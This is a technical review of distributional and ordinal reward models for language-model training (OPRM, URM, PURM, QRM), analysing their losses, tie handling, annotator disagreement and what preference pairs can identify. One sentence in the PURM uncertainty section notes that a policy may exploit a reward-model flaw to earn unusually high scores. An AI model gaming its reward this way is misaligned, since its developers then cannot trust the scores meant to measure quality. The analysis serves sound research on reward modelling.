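If the digits 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.15, and the other digits have almost none, these three probabilities sum to 0.50. Dividing each by that sum gives a level distribution of 10% on 6, 60% on 7 and 30% on 8.

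The missing 50% belongs to other tokens, such as a space or the first word of a sentence. Renormalising discards it, so the result would be the same if the three digits had probabilities of 0.0005, 0.0030 and 0.0015 and the model were about to write something other than a grade. A developer should check the sum before dividing by it, especially for an untrained model. Training on the renormalised probabilities doesn't directly raise the sum, because the logits of the non-digit tokens cancel out of the formula and get no gradient.

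The scale stops at 9 because of how language models split text into tokens. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, mainstream tokenizers store each digit from 0 to 9 as one token but split 10 and above into several. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model would start both the worst and the best grade with the token "1". A probability of 0.3 for that token would then be ambiguous until the model had also computed the token after it:

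P(10) = P("1") · P("0" after "1")

The paper describes the computation needed for multi-token scores as prohibitive. That seems exaggerated for a scale from 1 to 10, which needs only one extra step, but finer scales need more computation. Adding 0 to the digits 1 to 9 gives a tenth level without a second token, and OPRM's developers also trained a version that way. For more levels, a developer could use other single tokens, such as letters, or a new output layer.

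### A classification layer or a latent score

A classification layer computes one logit per level from the vector h at the end of the response, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(s = k | x, y) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

With nine levels and a vector of 4,096 numbers, the new layer adds 36,873 parameters. It can have any number of levels, and all of the probability falls on them. But its weights start out random, so it has to learn what each level means from the training data. The language model has already learned what the digit tokens mean from ordinary text.

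A latent score needs fewer parameters. This is the ordered-logit model again, with the score r of a single response in place of a score difference and eight thresholds ζₖ between the nine levels:

P(s ≤ k | x, y) = σ(ζₖ − r(x, y))

All responses share the same thresholds, so the score alone determines the distribution. Two responses with the same score get the same distribution, even if annotators all find one mediocre and are split over the other.

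### A mean and a spread

A Gaussian reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, which define a bell curve over possible scores. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train such a model, URM, on the HelpSteer2 ratings. URM outputs a separate mean and standard deviation for each rated attribute, such as helpfulness, and combines the attributes into one reward with a weighted sum.

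For a rating R, the likelihood loss is, up to a constant,

L = (R − μ)² / (2s²) + log s

A large spread reduces the penalty for missing the rating, but when the prediction is close, it increases the loss through the second term. If half of a group of similar responses are rated 1 and half are rated 3, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a mean of 2 and a spread of 1.

Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random score from the bell curve and penalising its squared distance from the rating. On average, this loss equals

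(μ − R)² + s²

Any spread now increases the loss, whatever the ratings are, so training pushes the spread towards zero. Lou and colleagues saw it fall to around 0.01. The version trained this way still ranked responses better. The table gives RewardBench scores for URMs built from two existing reward models.

| Version | From Skywork's model | From FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
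| No spread, ordinary regression | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Spread, sampled squared error | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Spread, likelihood loss | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The only version with a meaningful spread scores lowest of the three new ones, so URM's strong RewardBench results are not evidence that modelling the distribution of ratings improves ranking. The comparison is also uneven, because Lou and colleagues averaged the weights of two training runs for the sampled version but not for the likelihood version.

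PURM, from Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, outputs the same two numbers but learns them from preference pairs. It averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both bell curves:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = ∫ σ(z) · N(z | μ₁ − μ₂, √(s₁² + s₂²)) dz

Here N is the density of a bell curve with the given mean and standard deviation. The spread pulls predictions towards 50%. A narrower spread therefore usually raises the probability of the annotator's choice when the chosen response has the higher mean, and usually lowers it otherwise. For example, if the gap between the means is −2, a combined spread of 2 raises that probability from 12% to about 23%. A network that ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly will therefore tend to shrink its spreads almost everywhere.

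A preference pair doesn't determine how wide the spread should be. A gap of 2 between two responses' mean scores, with no spread, predicts an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, but so does a gap of 3.2 with a combined spread of 2. On RewardBench, PURM scored 84.2% and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 82.9%, so predicting a spread didn't lower the score there.

### Predicted quantiles

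A quantile is a value that a given share of outcomes falls below. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and if the 0.9 quantile of a response's ratings is 8, then 90% of them lie below about 8. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For the quantile τ, a prediction q and a rating R, the loss is

- τ · (R − q) if the rating is at or above the prediction
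- (1 − τ) · (q − R) if it is below

For the 0.9 quantile, a prediction 2 points too low has a loss of 1.8, compared with 0.2 for one 2 points too high. The average loss is lowest when about nine in ten ratings fall below the prediction.

Dorka's reward model, QRM, fits these quantiles for 19 attributes from existing datasets, such as truthfulness and code readability. It uses 361 separate linear models on top of a frozen Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters. Freezing the large network keeps training compute low because the network has to process each response only once. But since each quantile has its own linear model, the loss doesn't prevent the predicted 0.6 quantile from falling below the predicted 0.5 quantile. The 19 quantiles also give no detail about the lowest or highest 5% of the distribution.

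A second network reads the prompt and chooses a weight g for each attribute m. QRM then combines the attributes quantile by quantile:

Q(τ) = Σₘ gₘ · Qₘ(τ)

Averaging quantiles doesn't produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls the result one. Suppose a response's helpfulness is known with certainty to be 0.9 and its safety 0.1, and the two are weighted equally. A mixture would have half its probability at 0.9 and half at 0.1, whereas every averaged quantile is 0.5. That is a sensible total score, but it hides the conflict between the attributes. If the attributes are uncertain, the formula gives the distribution of the total only when they all rise and fall together.

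QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench. ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts a single number for each attribute, scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting annotations better, but the sampling error is about half a point, and the experiment didn't vary the amount of conflict.

### Which outputs can have two peaks

Imagine a joke that half of all annotators rate 2 and half rate 8. The outputs differ in how well they can represent it.

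| Output | Best description of the joke | Two peaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Digit probabilities | 50% on 2 and 50% on 8 | Yes |
| Classification layer | 50% on 2 and 50% on 8 | Yes |
| Latent score with thresholds | Most probability on neighbouring levels | Not for a particular response |
| Mean and spread | Bell curve with mean 5 and spread 3 | No |
| Quantiles | Lower quantiles at 2, upper quantiles at 8 | Yes |

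The bell curve is highest at 5, a rating nobody gave. It puts about 26% of its probability between 4 and 6, and another 18% outside the 1-to-9 scale. A latent score can produce a dip if two thresholds lie close together, since the level between them then gets little probability. But the dip would appear at the same level for every response, because it comes from the scale rather than the joke.

A model that can represent two peaks may not learn them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* names two-peaked distributions as an advantage of OPRM for handling disagreement between annotators, but none of its main experiments compares a predicted distribution with several annotators' ratings of the same response.

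### Losses that respect the order of the levels

A developer can train the level distribution directly if each response has a numeric rating. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct level. This loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other levels.

Suppose the true rating is 9. One model puts 10% on level 9, 83% on level 8 and 1% on each of the other seven levels. A second model also puts 10% on level 9, but it puts the 83% on level 1. Cross-entropy is −log 0.10, or 2.30, for both, although the first model is nearly right and the second is badly wrong.

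One remedy is to soften the label. Instead of putting the whole target on the true level t, the developer spreads some of it over the neighbours:

qₖ = exp(−|k − t|) / Σⱼ exp(−|j − t|)

For a rating of 9, the target becomes 63% on level 9, 23% on level 8, 9% on level 7 and less on each lower level. Diaz and Marathe proposed this kind of label for computer vision in 2019, in a method called SORD, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* cites as an inspiration.

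Cumulative losses leave the label alone and compare running totals. Let F(k) be the predicted probability of level k or lower, and let G(k) be 1 if the true rating is k or lower and 0 otherwise. The ranked probability score, which weather forecasters have long used, is

RPS = Σₖ (F(k) − G(k))², with k running from 1 to 8

Each level by which a prediction is off makes one more running total wrong, up to all eight. A developer can also replace the squared differences with a logarithmic penalty for each of the eight boundaries, much as the all-threshold loss does for comparisons.

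| Loss | 83% on level 8 | 83% on level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Cross-entropy with softened label | 2.12 | 3.15 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.82 | 5.99 |
| Logarithmic penalty per boundary | 2.59 | 16.14 |

All three alternatives give the near miss a lower loss, but softened labels also distort the predicted distribution. If every annotator gives a response a 9, the softened loss is lowest when the model assigns that level a probability of only 63%. The remaining spread comes from how the developer softened the labels, not from disagreement among annotators. Both cumulative losses avoid this because, like plain cross-entropy, they are lowest on average when the prediction matches the true distribution of ratings.

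With unlimited data and a flexible network, plain cross-entropy would also find the right distribution. A loss that accounts for the order of the levels helps when data is scarce, because the model then also learns about level 8 from a response rated 9. The losses for bell curves and quantiles already account for order, since both depend on the distance between the prediction and the rating.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares OPRM with a control, an ordinary classifier trained on the labels good, normal and bad with no information about their order. When only the most probable class was used as the score, the classifier averaged 54.3% on four benchmarks, probably because three possible outputs lead to many ties. It averaged 70.6% when the classes were coded as 8, 5 and 2 and averaged by probability. OPRM, trained on the same labels together with the preferences,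 reached 73.9%. The experiment didn't include a classifier with an order-aware loss, so it doesn't establish how much of the remaining 3.3-point gap comes from ignoring the order.

### Training on several annotators' ratings

When several people rate the same response, their ratings form a histogram. Ratings of 2, 2, 8, 8 and 8 give shares h of 40% on level 2 and 60% on level 8. The model can learn these shares with the loss

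L = −Σₖ hₖ · log pₖ

This equals the average of the ordinary cross-entropies for the five ratings, so a developer can train on each rating separately. Averaging the ratings would hide the disagreement between annotators. The average here is 5.6, which rounds to 6, a level no annotator chose.

In a game, an algorithm can build a histogram of rewards by trying the same action many times. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards that have an order but no numerical size. Their method keeps a weighted count of the reward levels that follow each action and divides by the total to get probabilities. For larger problems, they use a neural network with one output per level. On several standard test problems, it did about as well as learning from numerical rewards. For a language model's response, the repeated ratings have to come from several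 annotators, which costs far more than replaying a game.

The number of ratings each response needs depends on how the ratings will be used. One can be enough for fitting the model, because the network pools information from similar responses. If it is trained on many jokes of the same kind with one rating each, it can still learn that half of the ratings are low and half are high.

Checking the predicted distribution for a single response takes many more annotators per response than checking whether distributions are right on average. If half of all annotators would rate a response high, the share of high ratings in a sample of n has a standard error of 0.5/√n, which is 29 percentage points for three annotators, 22 for five, 10 for 25 and 5 for 100. Three annotators would have a 25% chance of agreeing unanimously on such a response. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators for most pairs,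 so it could be used to check whether predicted distributions are right on average, but not whether any single one is.

The experiments on URM, QRM and OPRM did not test the value of such histograms. URM's loss uses one score per attribute for each response, and Dorka lists training on raw, conflicting labels as future work. The quality levels in OPRM's general data are based on ratings from GPT-4o. Six experts labelled its role-play data, but a label counted only if at least two of them agreed on it. This rule improves label quality but removes some of the disagreement that a distribution could represent.

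### Disagreement or lack of knowledge

A wide distribution can mean that people disagree about how good a response is, or that the model can't estimate its quality reliably. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it won't make annotators agree.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes the variance of OPRM's distributions as a measure of the model's confidence. It also says that the distributions capture disagreement between annotators, but the output alone can't support both interpretations.

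Suppose a developer collects one rating each for 100 jokes and 100 proofs. Annotators are evenly split over every joke, so each joke is equally likely to get a 1 or a 9. They agree about every proof, giving a 9 to the half that are correct and a 1 to the half that are wrong. A reward model that can't tell correct proofs from wrong ones does best by predicting 50% on 1 and 50% on 9 for every joke and every proof. The loss is the same for both, so training can't separate disagreement among annotators from the model's own uncertainty.

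A second rating per response would show how often annotators disagree. Two annotators would always agree about a proof but only half the time about a joke. Even a few repeated ratings are therefore valuable, although they don't add variety to the training data.

Another common approach is to train several reward models and compare them. Imagine three models that are each certain of a different level, namely 2, 5 and 8. Imagine three others that each put a third of the probability on each of those levels. Averaging gives the same distribution in both cases, with a variance of 6, but the variance has different sources:

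total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their means

For the three certain models, all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models, which suggests that they lack the data to settle the question. For the others, all of it comes from the spread within each model's distribution.

However, comparing models doesn't reveal a weakness they all share. In the example with the proofs, three models with the same weakness would all predict an even split, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the annotators disagree.

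Lou and colleagues tested both measures on multiplications of large random numbers, which were unfamiliar to the models, and on examples from the training data. They trained three URMs with different random seeds and used the largest difference between their rewards as the sign of ignorance. As expected, the rewards differed more on the multiplications. The spread within a single URM, which Lou and colleagues interpret as disagreement between people, was also much larger on the multiplications. But the three answers printed in the paper's appendix are all correct, and annotators with a calculator would have had no reason to disagree about them, so the spread within one model evidently reflects ignorance as well.

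The spread may still be useful for deciding which rewards to trust, even without a clear interpretation. Predictions with low uncertainty were more accurate on held-out pairs. When Lou and colleagues used URM's full rewards in reinforcement learning, the policy won 60.2% of comparisons against its starting model. It won more when they penalised responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

PURM measures uncertainty differently. Its developers argue that a wide bell curve is no problem if it lies far from all the others, so they use the overlap between curves:

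BC = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

Identical curves have an overlap of 1. Two curves with a spread of 1 and means 2 apart have an overlap of 0.61. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other responses, including ones to other prompts.

This measure has two weaknesses. Preference pairs don't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt, so the overlaps between responses to different prompts are partly arbitrary. The measure also treats unusually high scores as certain, because they overlap with few others. A policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model may produce responses that get such scores.

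Sun and colleagues tested the measure on both kinds of uncertainty. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the average overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell. This is the right pattern, but the learned spread may contribute little to it. Noisy labels also shrink the gaps between scores in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so curves with a fixed spread would overlap more too.

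The overlap was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on RewardBench's chat questions. The chat questions are an easy case, though, because some pair a response rated 10 with one rated 1. The scores of two such responses should be far apart, which lowers the overlap even if the model has no more knowledge of the topic. Unlike the three URMs, an ensemble of five ordinary reward models showed about the same uncertainty everywhere in this test, so comparing models doesn't reliably flag unfamiliar inputs either.

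In the *RewardUQ* (2026) framework, a reward model outputs a score with a lower and an upper bound, which express the uncertainty that comes from finite training data. These bounds also determine bounds on the preference probability. If the first response has a score between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, the probability of preferring the first lies between σ(0) and σ(3), or 50% and 95%. Disagreement between annotators is represented separately, by the preference probability itself. A probability of 50% with narrow bounds means that annotators are split, while bounds from 5% to 95% mean that the model had too little data to determine the preference.

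## Training the distribution from preference pairs alone

A preference pair contains no quality levels, so the losses for ratings don't apply to it. OPRM instead computes a single preference probability from the two responses' distributions over levels and trains on that. The label constrains only this one number, although two distributions over nine levels together have 16 free probabilities.

### The chance that one draw beats another

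*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats the quality of each response as a random variable. Let p_c be the density of the chosen response's quality and p_r that of the rejected one's, both on a scale from a to b. Imagine drawing one value from each, independently. The preference probability is the chance that the chosen draw is higher:

P(S_c > S_r) = ∫ₐᵇ p_c(s) · [∫ₐˢ p_r(t) dt] ds

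The inner integral is the chance that the rejected draw falls below s, and the outer one averages this chance over the chosen response's possible values. With nine levels, the integrals become sums:

P = Σᵢ p_c(i) · Σⱼ p_r(j), with i running from 1 to 9 and j from 1 to i − 1

The loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the chosen response has a higher quality level than the rejected one. With nine levels for each response, there are 81 possible combinations. P is the sum of the probabilities of the 36 in which the chosen response is higher. The chosen response is lower in another 36 and tied in the remaining 9.

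A scale of five levels is enough for an example:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Rejected response | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance that the rejected draw is lower | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Multiplying the first row by the third and adding the products gives 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.71, the probability that the chosen response wins. The draws tie with probability 0.19, and the rejected response wins with probability 0.10. The loss is −log 0.71, or 0.34.

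The expected scores are 3.9 and 2.7. With the same gap of 1.2, a Bradley–Terry model would give the chosen response a 0.77 probability of winning. OPRM's prediction depends on more than the gap. If the chosen response were certain to be a 4 and the rejected one certain to be a 3, the gap would be only 1, but OPRM would predict that the chosen response wins every time.

Before OPRM, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models with nearly the same objective in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They used the same double sum over evenly spaced values, but counted half of each tie as a win, whereas OPRM leaves ties out. The OPRM paper doesn't cite them. OPRM also differs in reading the distribution from digit tokens, a technique from earlier work.

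Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a version with bell curves, for which the integral has a simple form:

P = Φ((μ_c − μ_r) / √(s_c² + s_r²))

Here μ and s are the mean and spread of each curve, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The OPRM paper says it moves from a continuous scale to levels because there is no closed form. That reason holds for arbitrary densities, but not for bell curves.

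### Bradley–Terry as a special case

The Bradley–Terry model follows from the integral under one assumption about the random part of quality. Suppose each response has a fixed score r, and its quality is r plus an error from a standard Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve with a longer tail on the right. The rejected draw then falls below s with probability exp(−exp(r_r − s)), and the chosen response has density exp(r_c − s) · exp(−exp(r_c − s)). Substituting u = exp(−s) gives

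P = ∫ exp(r_c) · exp(−u · (exp(r_c) + exp(r_r))) du, with u running from 0 to ∞

= exp(r_c) / (exp(r_c) + exp(r_r)) = σ(r_c − r_r)

The proof in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* is shorter because it directly assumes that the difference between the two draws has a logistic distribution with mean r_c − r_r and scale 1. The difference has this same distribution when the draws have independent Gumbel errors.

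Bradley–Terry is a special case of the general approach of modelling quality as a distribution, but not of OPRM, because it needs an unbounded scale. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between two quality draws follows a logistic distribution and can take any value, while two draws between 1 and 9 can never differ by more than 8. The paper defines quality on a bounded interval in its main text but integrates over the whole real line in its proof.

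Bradley–Terry training can widen the gap between two scores indefinitely, but OPRM's bounded scale prevents this by keeping expected scores between 1 and 9. The loss for a single pair still has no minimum, because softmax never gives a level a probability of exactly 0. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by concentrating the distributions further.

### The push towards the ends of the scale

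P is linear in each distribution, so its derivatives are simple:

∂P/∂p_c(k) = P(S_r < k) and ∂P/∂p_r(k) = P(S_c > k)

If a small amount ε of the chosen response's probability moves from level k to level k + 1, P rises by ε · p_r(k), because the chosen draw now beats a rejected draw at level k instead of tying with it. In the example, moving 0.1 from level 3 to level 4 raises P from 0.71 to 0.75. Moving the rejected response's probability down has a similar effect. No such move can lower P, and the paper concludes that training drives chosen responses towards the top level and rejected ones towards the bottom.

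The network doesn't adjust probabilities directly, however. It adjusts the logits behind them, and for the logit z_c(k) of the chosen response the push (the negative derivative of the loss) is

−∂L/∂z_c(k) = p_c(k) · P(S_r < k) / P − p_c(k)

The first term is the probability that the chosen draw was at level k, given that it won. So training moves each level's probability towards its share of the winning draws.

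| Level | Chosen: probability | Share of wins | Push | Rejected: probability | Share of wins | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | +0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the right half, "share of wins" means the share of draws in which the rejected response lost, because those draws agree with the label.

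The push towards the ends is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests, because it depends on overlap between the two distributions. If the chosen response is certain to be a 6 and the rejected one certain to be a 4, P is already 1, and nothing pushes them to 9 and 1. Training still favours the extremes because the network rates each response without seeing the other. A response of a kind that usually wins has to be rated above all its likely rivals, and the top level is the safest choice.

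A level with almost no probability also gets almost no gradient, however useful it would be. The shape of the final distribution therefore depends partly on the initial distribution, which matters when interpreting that shape.

### How the loss treats ties

OPRM counts only strict wins, so it penalizes a tie as much as a win for the rejected response. Two responses with identical uniform distributions over nine levels tie with probability 1/9. Each wins with probability 4/9, although a sensible prediction for two indistinguishable responses would be 1/2. The problem gets worse as the model becomes more certain that both responses belong at the same level. If both have 99% on level 9 and 1% on level 8, the chosen one wins with probability of only about 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. If both have 100% on level 9, the loss is infinite.

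Writing W, T and R for the probabilities that the chosen response wins, ties and loses, one can split the loss into two parts:

−log W = −log(W / (W + R)) − log(1 − T)

The first part of the loss measures how well the model predicts the winner when there is one. The second penalizes the probability the model puts on ties. In the worked example they are 0.13 and 0.21, so most of the loss comes from ties rather than from ranking the pair wrongly.

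Counting half of each tie as a win removes the penalty. The preference probability becomes W + T/2, which is 0.805 in the example, with a loss of 0.22. Two identical distributions get a probability of 1/2, whatever their shape. Zap and colleagues also count ties this way when they compare the reward distributions of two actions in a game.

Which formula fits depends on how tied pairs were handled during annotation. If annotators had to choose and picked at random when they saw no difference, it is right to count half the tie probability as a win. Liu and colleagues, in their work on ordinal feedback, point out that the usual set-up discards tied pairs. The label then records which response won, given that one did, so the matching probability is W / (W + R). The strict formula would be right if annotators could declare a tie and the developer kept those pairs, training on them with a loss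 of −log T. OPRM's objective has no such term, so its training penalises probability placed on ties in every pair and never rewards it.

The penalty could still help with ranking, since it forces some separation between responses of nearly equal quality. In one of the paper's case studies, two responses both answer a grammar question correctly, and OPRM scores them 8.08 and 6.76. But a Bradley–Terry model also separates these two, and the paper includes no experiment that treats ties differently.

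### What an evenly split pair allows

The OPRM paper claims that wide distributions indicate uncertainty and that multiple peaks capture disagreement among annotators. An evenly split pair is a good test of both claims. Suppose half of the labels prefer response A and half prefer response B. The table gives the average loss for several pairs of distributions on the 1-to-9 scale.

| Response A | Response B | A wins | Tie | B wins | Loss, strict | Loss, half of each tie |
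|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 1, half on 9 | All on 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All on 5 | Half on 1, half on 9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Half on 4, half on 6 | All on 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| All on 5 | All on 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0.69 |

The first two rows fit equally well, although a different response is controversial in each. In the third row, the variance of A is 1 instead of 16, and the loss is still the same. So the pair doesn't determine which response has the wide distribution, how wide it is or whether it has two peaks.

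OPRM's strict loss is also lower for all three of these than for the uniform distributions, because they put no probability on ties. A developer who sees a two-peaked distribution might conclude that annotators are divided over that response, when the peaks may only be a way of avoiding ties. Giving both responses a 5 is the simplest way to describe an even split, but it has the highest loss of all. When half of each tie counts as a win, every row fits equally well, so artificial peaks no longer lower the loss, but the labels determine even less about the distribution's shape.

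Pairs don't determine the absolute quality level either. Moving both distributions in the five-level example up by four levels, to levels 5 to 9, raises the expected scores from 3.9 and 2.7 to 7.9 and 6.7, but the preference probability stays at 0.71. Spreading the five levels out to 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 gives expected scores of 6.7 and 3.5, and the probability is still 0.71. Any relabelling that keeps the levels in order leaves the probability unchanged, and the relabelling can differ from prompt to prompt. Same-prompt pairs leave an offset for each prompt undetermined with Bradley–Terry scores, and with distributions they also leave the spacing of the levels undetermined, within the limits of the scale.

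The OPRM paper's own definition of disagreement makes the claim about several peaks harder to support. An appendix gives the example of a pair of responses that one annotator labels "good" and "normal" and another labels "good" and "bad". Both annotators prefer the same response, so both produce the same preference pair. Preference pairs therefore don't record the disagreement that OPRM is meant to capture, which would require labels for the quality levels.

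### What a split vote can mean

Even if a developer knew exactly what share of votes each response would get, the reason for the split would stay hidden. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three situations that all produce an even split:

- every annotator is undecided and answers differently from one time to the next
- half of the annotators always prefer A and the other half always prefer B
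- nobody sees a difference, and the interface forces a choice

They prove how much room this leaves. Let μ be the average label, with +1 for A and −1 for B. Let α be the share of answers that would have been ties or abstentions if the interface had allowed them, and let τ be the variance between annotators' personal averages, which measures lasting disagreement. Anonymous forced choices determine μ, but they fit every combination with

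α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If 70% of votes go to A, μ is 0.4. The hidden share of ties can then be anything from 0 to 60%, and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.84 if there are no ties.

Two changes to data collection would settle this. Letting annotators abstain measures α directly. Asking the same annotator about a pair twice measures τ, because two different annotators disagree more often than one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer, by exactly τ/2. Saravanan and colleagues checked these results only on simulated data, but the argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on the reward model. OPRM's training pairs include neither abstentions nor repeated answers from the same annotator.

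Even repeated comparisons can fail to show which of two responses has the higher average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that rank the responses in opposite orders by average utility but have the same distribution of answers to d repeated comparisons per user. This is possible because the chance of any pattern of d answers is a polynomial of degree at most d in a user's preference probability, and no such polynomial exactly matches how average utility depends on that probability.

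### Independent draws and shared annotators

OPRM draws the two qualities independently, as if one annotator rated the first response and a different annotator rated the second. Real preferences come from one person looking at both. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the rest. The following ratings are invented to match this story:

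| Users | Response with grant information | Response without it |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, high income | 5 | 6 |
| 20%, low income | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 5.8 | 5.0 |

The response without the information wins 80% of comparisons. If OPRM had learned the right distributions, it would put 80% on 5 and 20% on 9 for the response with the information, and 80% on 6 and 20% on 1 for the response without it. With independent draws from these distributions, the response without the information would win only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comparisons. Because this is below the actual 80%, training on the preferences would move the model away from the correct distributions.

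*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) criticises the 2023 method for the same reason. A separate distribution for each item averages over the annotators and does not show which ratings came from the same group.

The expected score has the same problem. If the low-income users had rated the responses 6 and 5 instead of 9 and 1, the votes would be identical, but the averages would be 5.2 and 5.8, which reverses their order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons between all the responses aren't always enough to determine which one has the higher average utility. They also show that comparisons do give the correct order if the variation around each response's average is independent and has the same distribution for every response, and a mild technical requirement is met. A developer who wants the distribution's shape to differ between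 responses is assuming that this condition fails.

### What other pairs can add

A network learns from many pairs at once, and some sets of pairs do reveal a spread in a response's quality. Suppose response C always beats response B, while response A wins half of its comparisons against each of them. If A had a single fixed quality between theirs, it would always beat B and always lose to C. If its fixed quality were above both, it would always win, and if it were below both, it would always lose. Assuming the qualities are drawn independently, A's quality must therefore be above C's half of the time and below B's the other half.

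Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated this pattern using numbers from 0 to 1 as the items. Below 0.8, an item's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Their models learned only from comparisons but predicted a large variance for the items above 0.8 and not for the rest.

They then tried real preferences from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. In half the comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half the more harmless one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction applied. A dangerous but useful answer therefore wins some comparisons and loses others, much like A. The next table shows the share of the total variance that lies between the responses' mean scores. A lower share means more of the variance comes from the width of the individual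 distributions.

| Training data | Bell curves | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two kinds of labels widened the distributions, and the extra width was useful for avoiding harmful responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. The version with levels did so in 32.1% when it ranked responses by their mean, but in only 13.4% when it ranked them by the 0.01 quantile, a pessimistic estimate of their quality. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either ranking method.

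This is good evidence that pairs can teach a model which responses are contentious, but weaker evidence that the amount of spread is right. Even with a single labelling instruction, the version with levels attributed 37% to 47% of the variance to the spread within responses, and the experiment had no ratings from several people to compare this with. HH-RLHF is also a favourable case, because two instructions conflict in the same way across thousands of similar responses.

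In most preference datasets, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the pattern of A, B and C can arise only between responses that the network treats as similar. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, notes that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

Choices among three responses would be more informative than pairwise preferences. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies utilities that follow a joint normal distribution, so that one person's opinions of different responses can be correlated. It proves that for three or more responses, infinitely many such models give the same pairwise probabilities, even when the arbitrary zero point and scale are fixed. Knowing how often each response is the best of three is enough to identify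 the model.

For example, if three responses, A, B and C, have the same average utility, each wins half of its pairwise comparisons, whatever the spreads and correlations. But if A's utility varies far more than that of B and C, A is the best of the three about half of the time and the worst the other half. With equal spreads and no correlation, A would be the best only a third of the time. OPRM's formula could be extended to choices among three responses by computing the chance that one draw exceeds both of the others, but it would still assume independent draws.

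### What the digits and the prompt can add

OPRM's distributions have some meaning before training on any preference pairs, because the language model knows about digits and the prompt describes the levels. Many solutions fit the pairs, but training is likely to end at one that resembles the starting point, because the push on each level is proportional to its current probability.

The results in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* suggest that the levels remain meaningful. Experts selected 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses, and the 32-billion-parameter OPRM trained only on pairs generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. In another test, the developers grouped the nine levels into bad, normal and good, and compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The average gap between the two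 fell from 26.7% before training on pairs to 10.6% after.

Training on pairs alone can't require a good response to score above 5, so something else must explain these results. The network may take the meaning of the levels from the digits and the prompt. Or it may have learned what chosen responses usually look like and give similar ones a high level, in which case the score would measure how likely a response is to beat a typical alternative. Replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols or reversing the descriptions in the prompt would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

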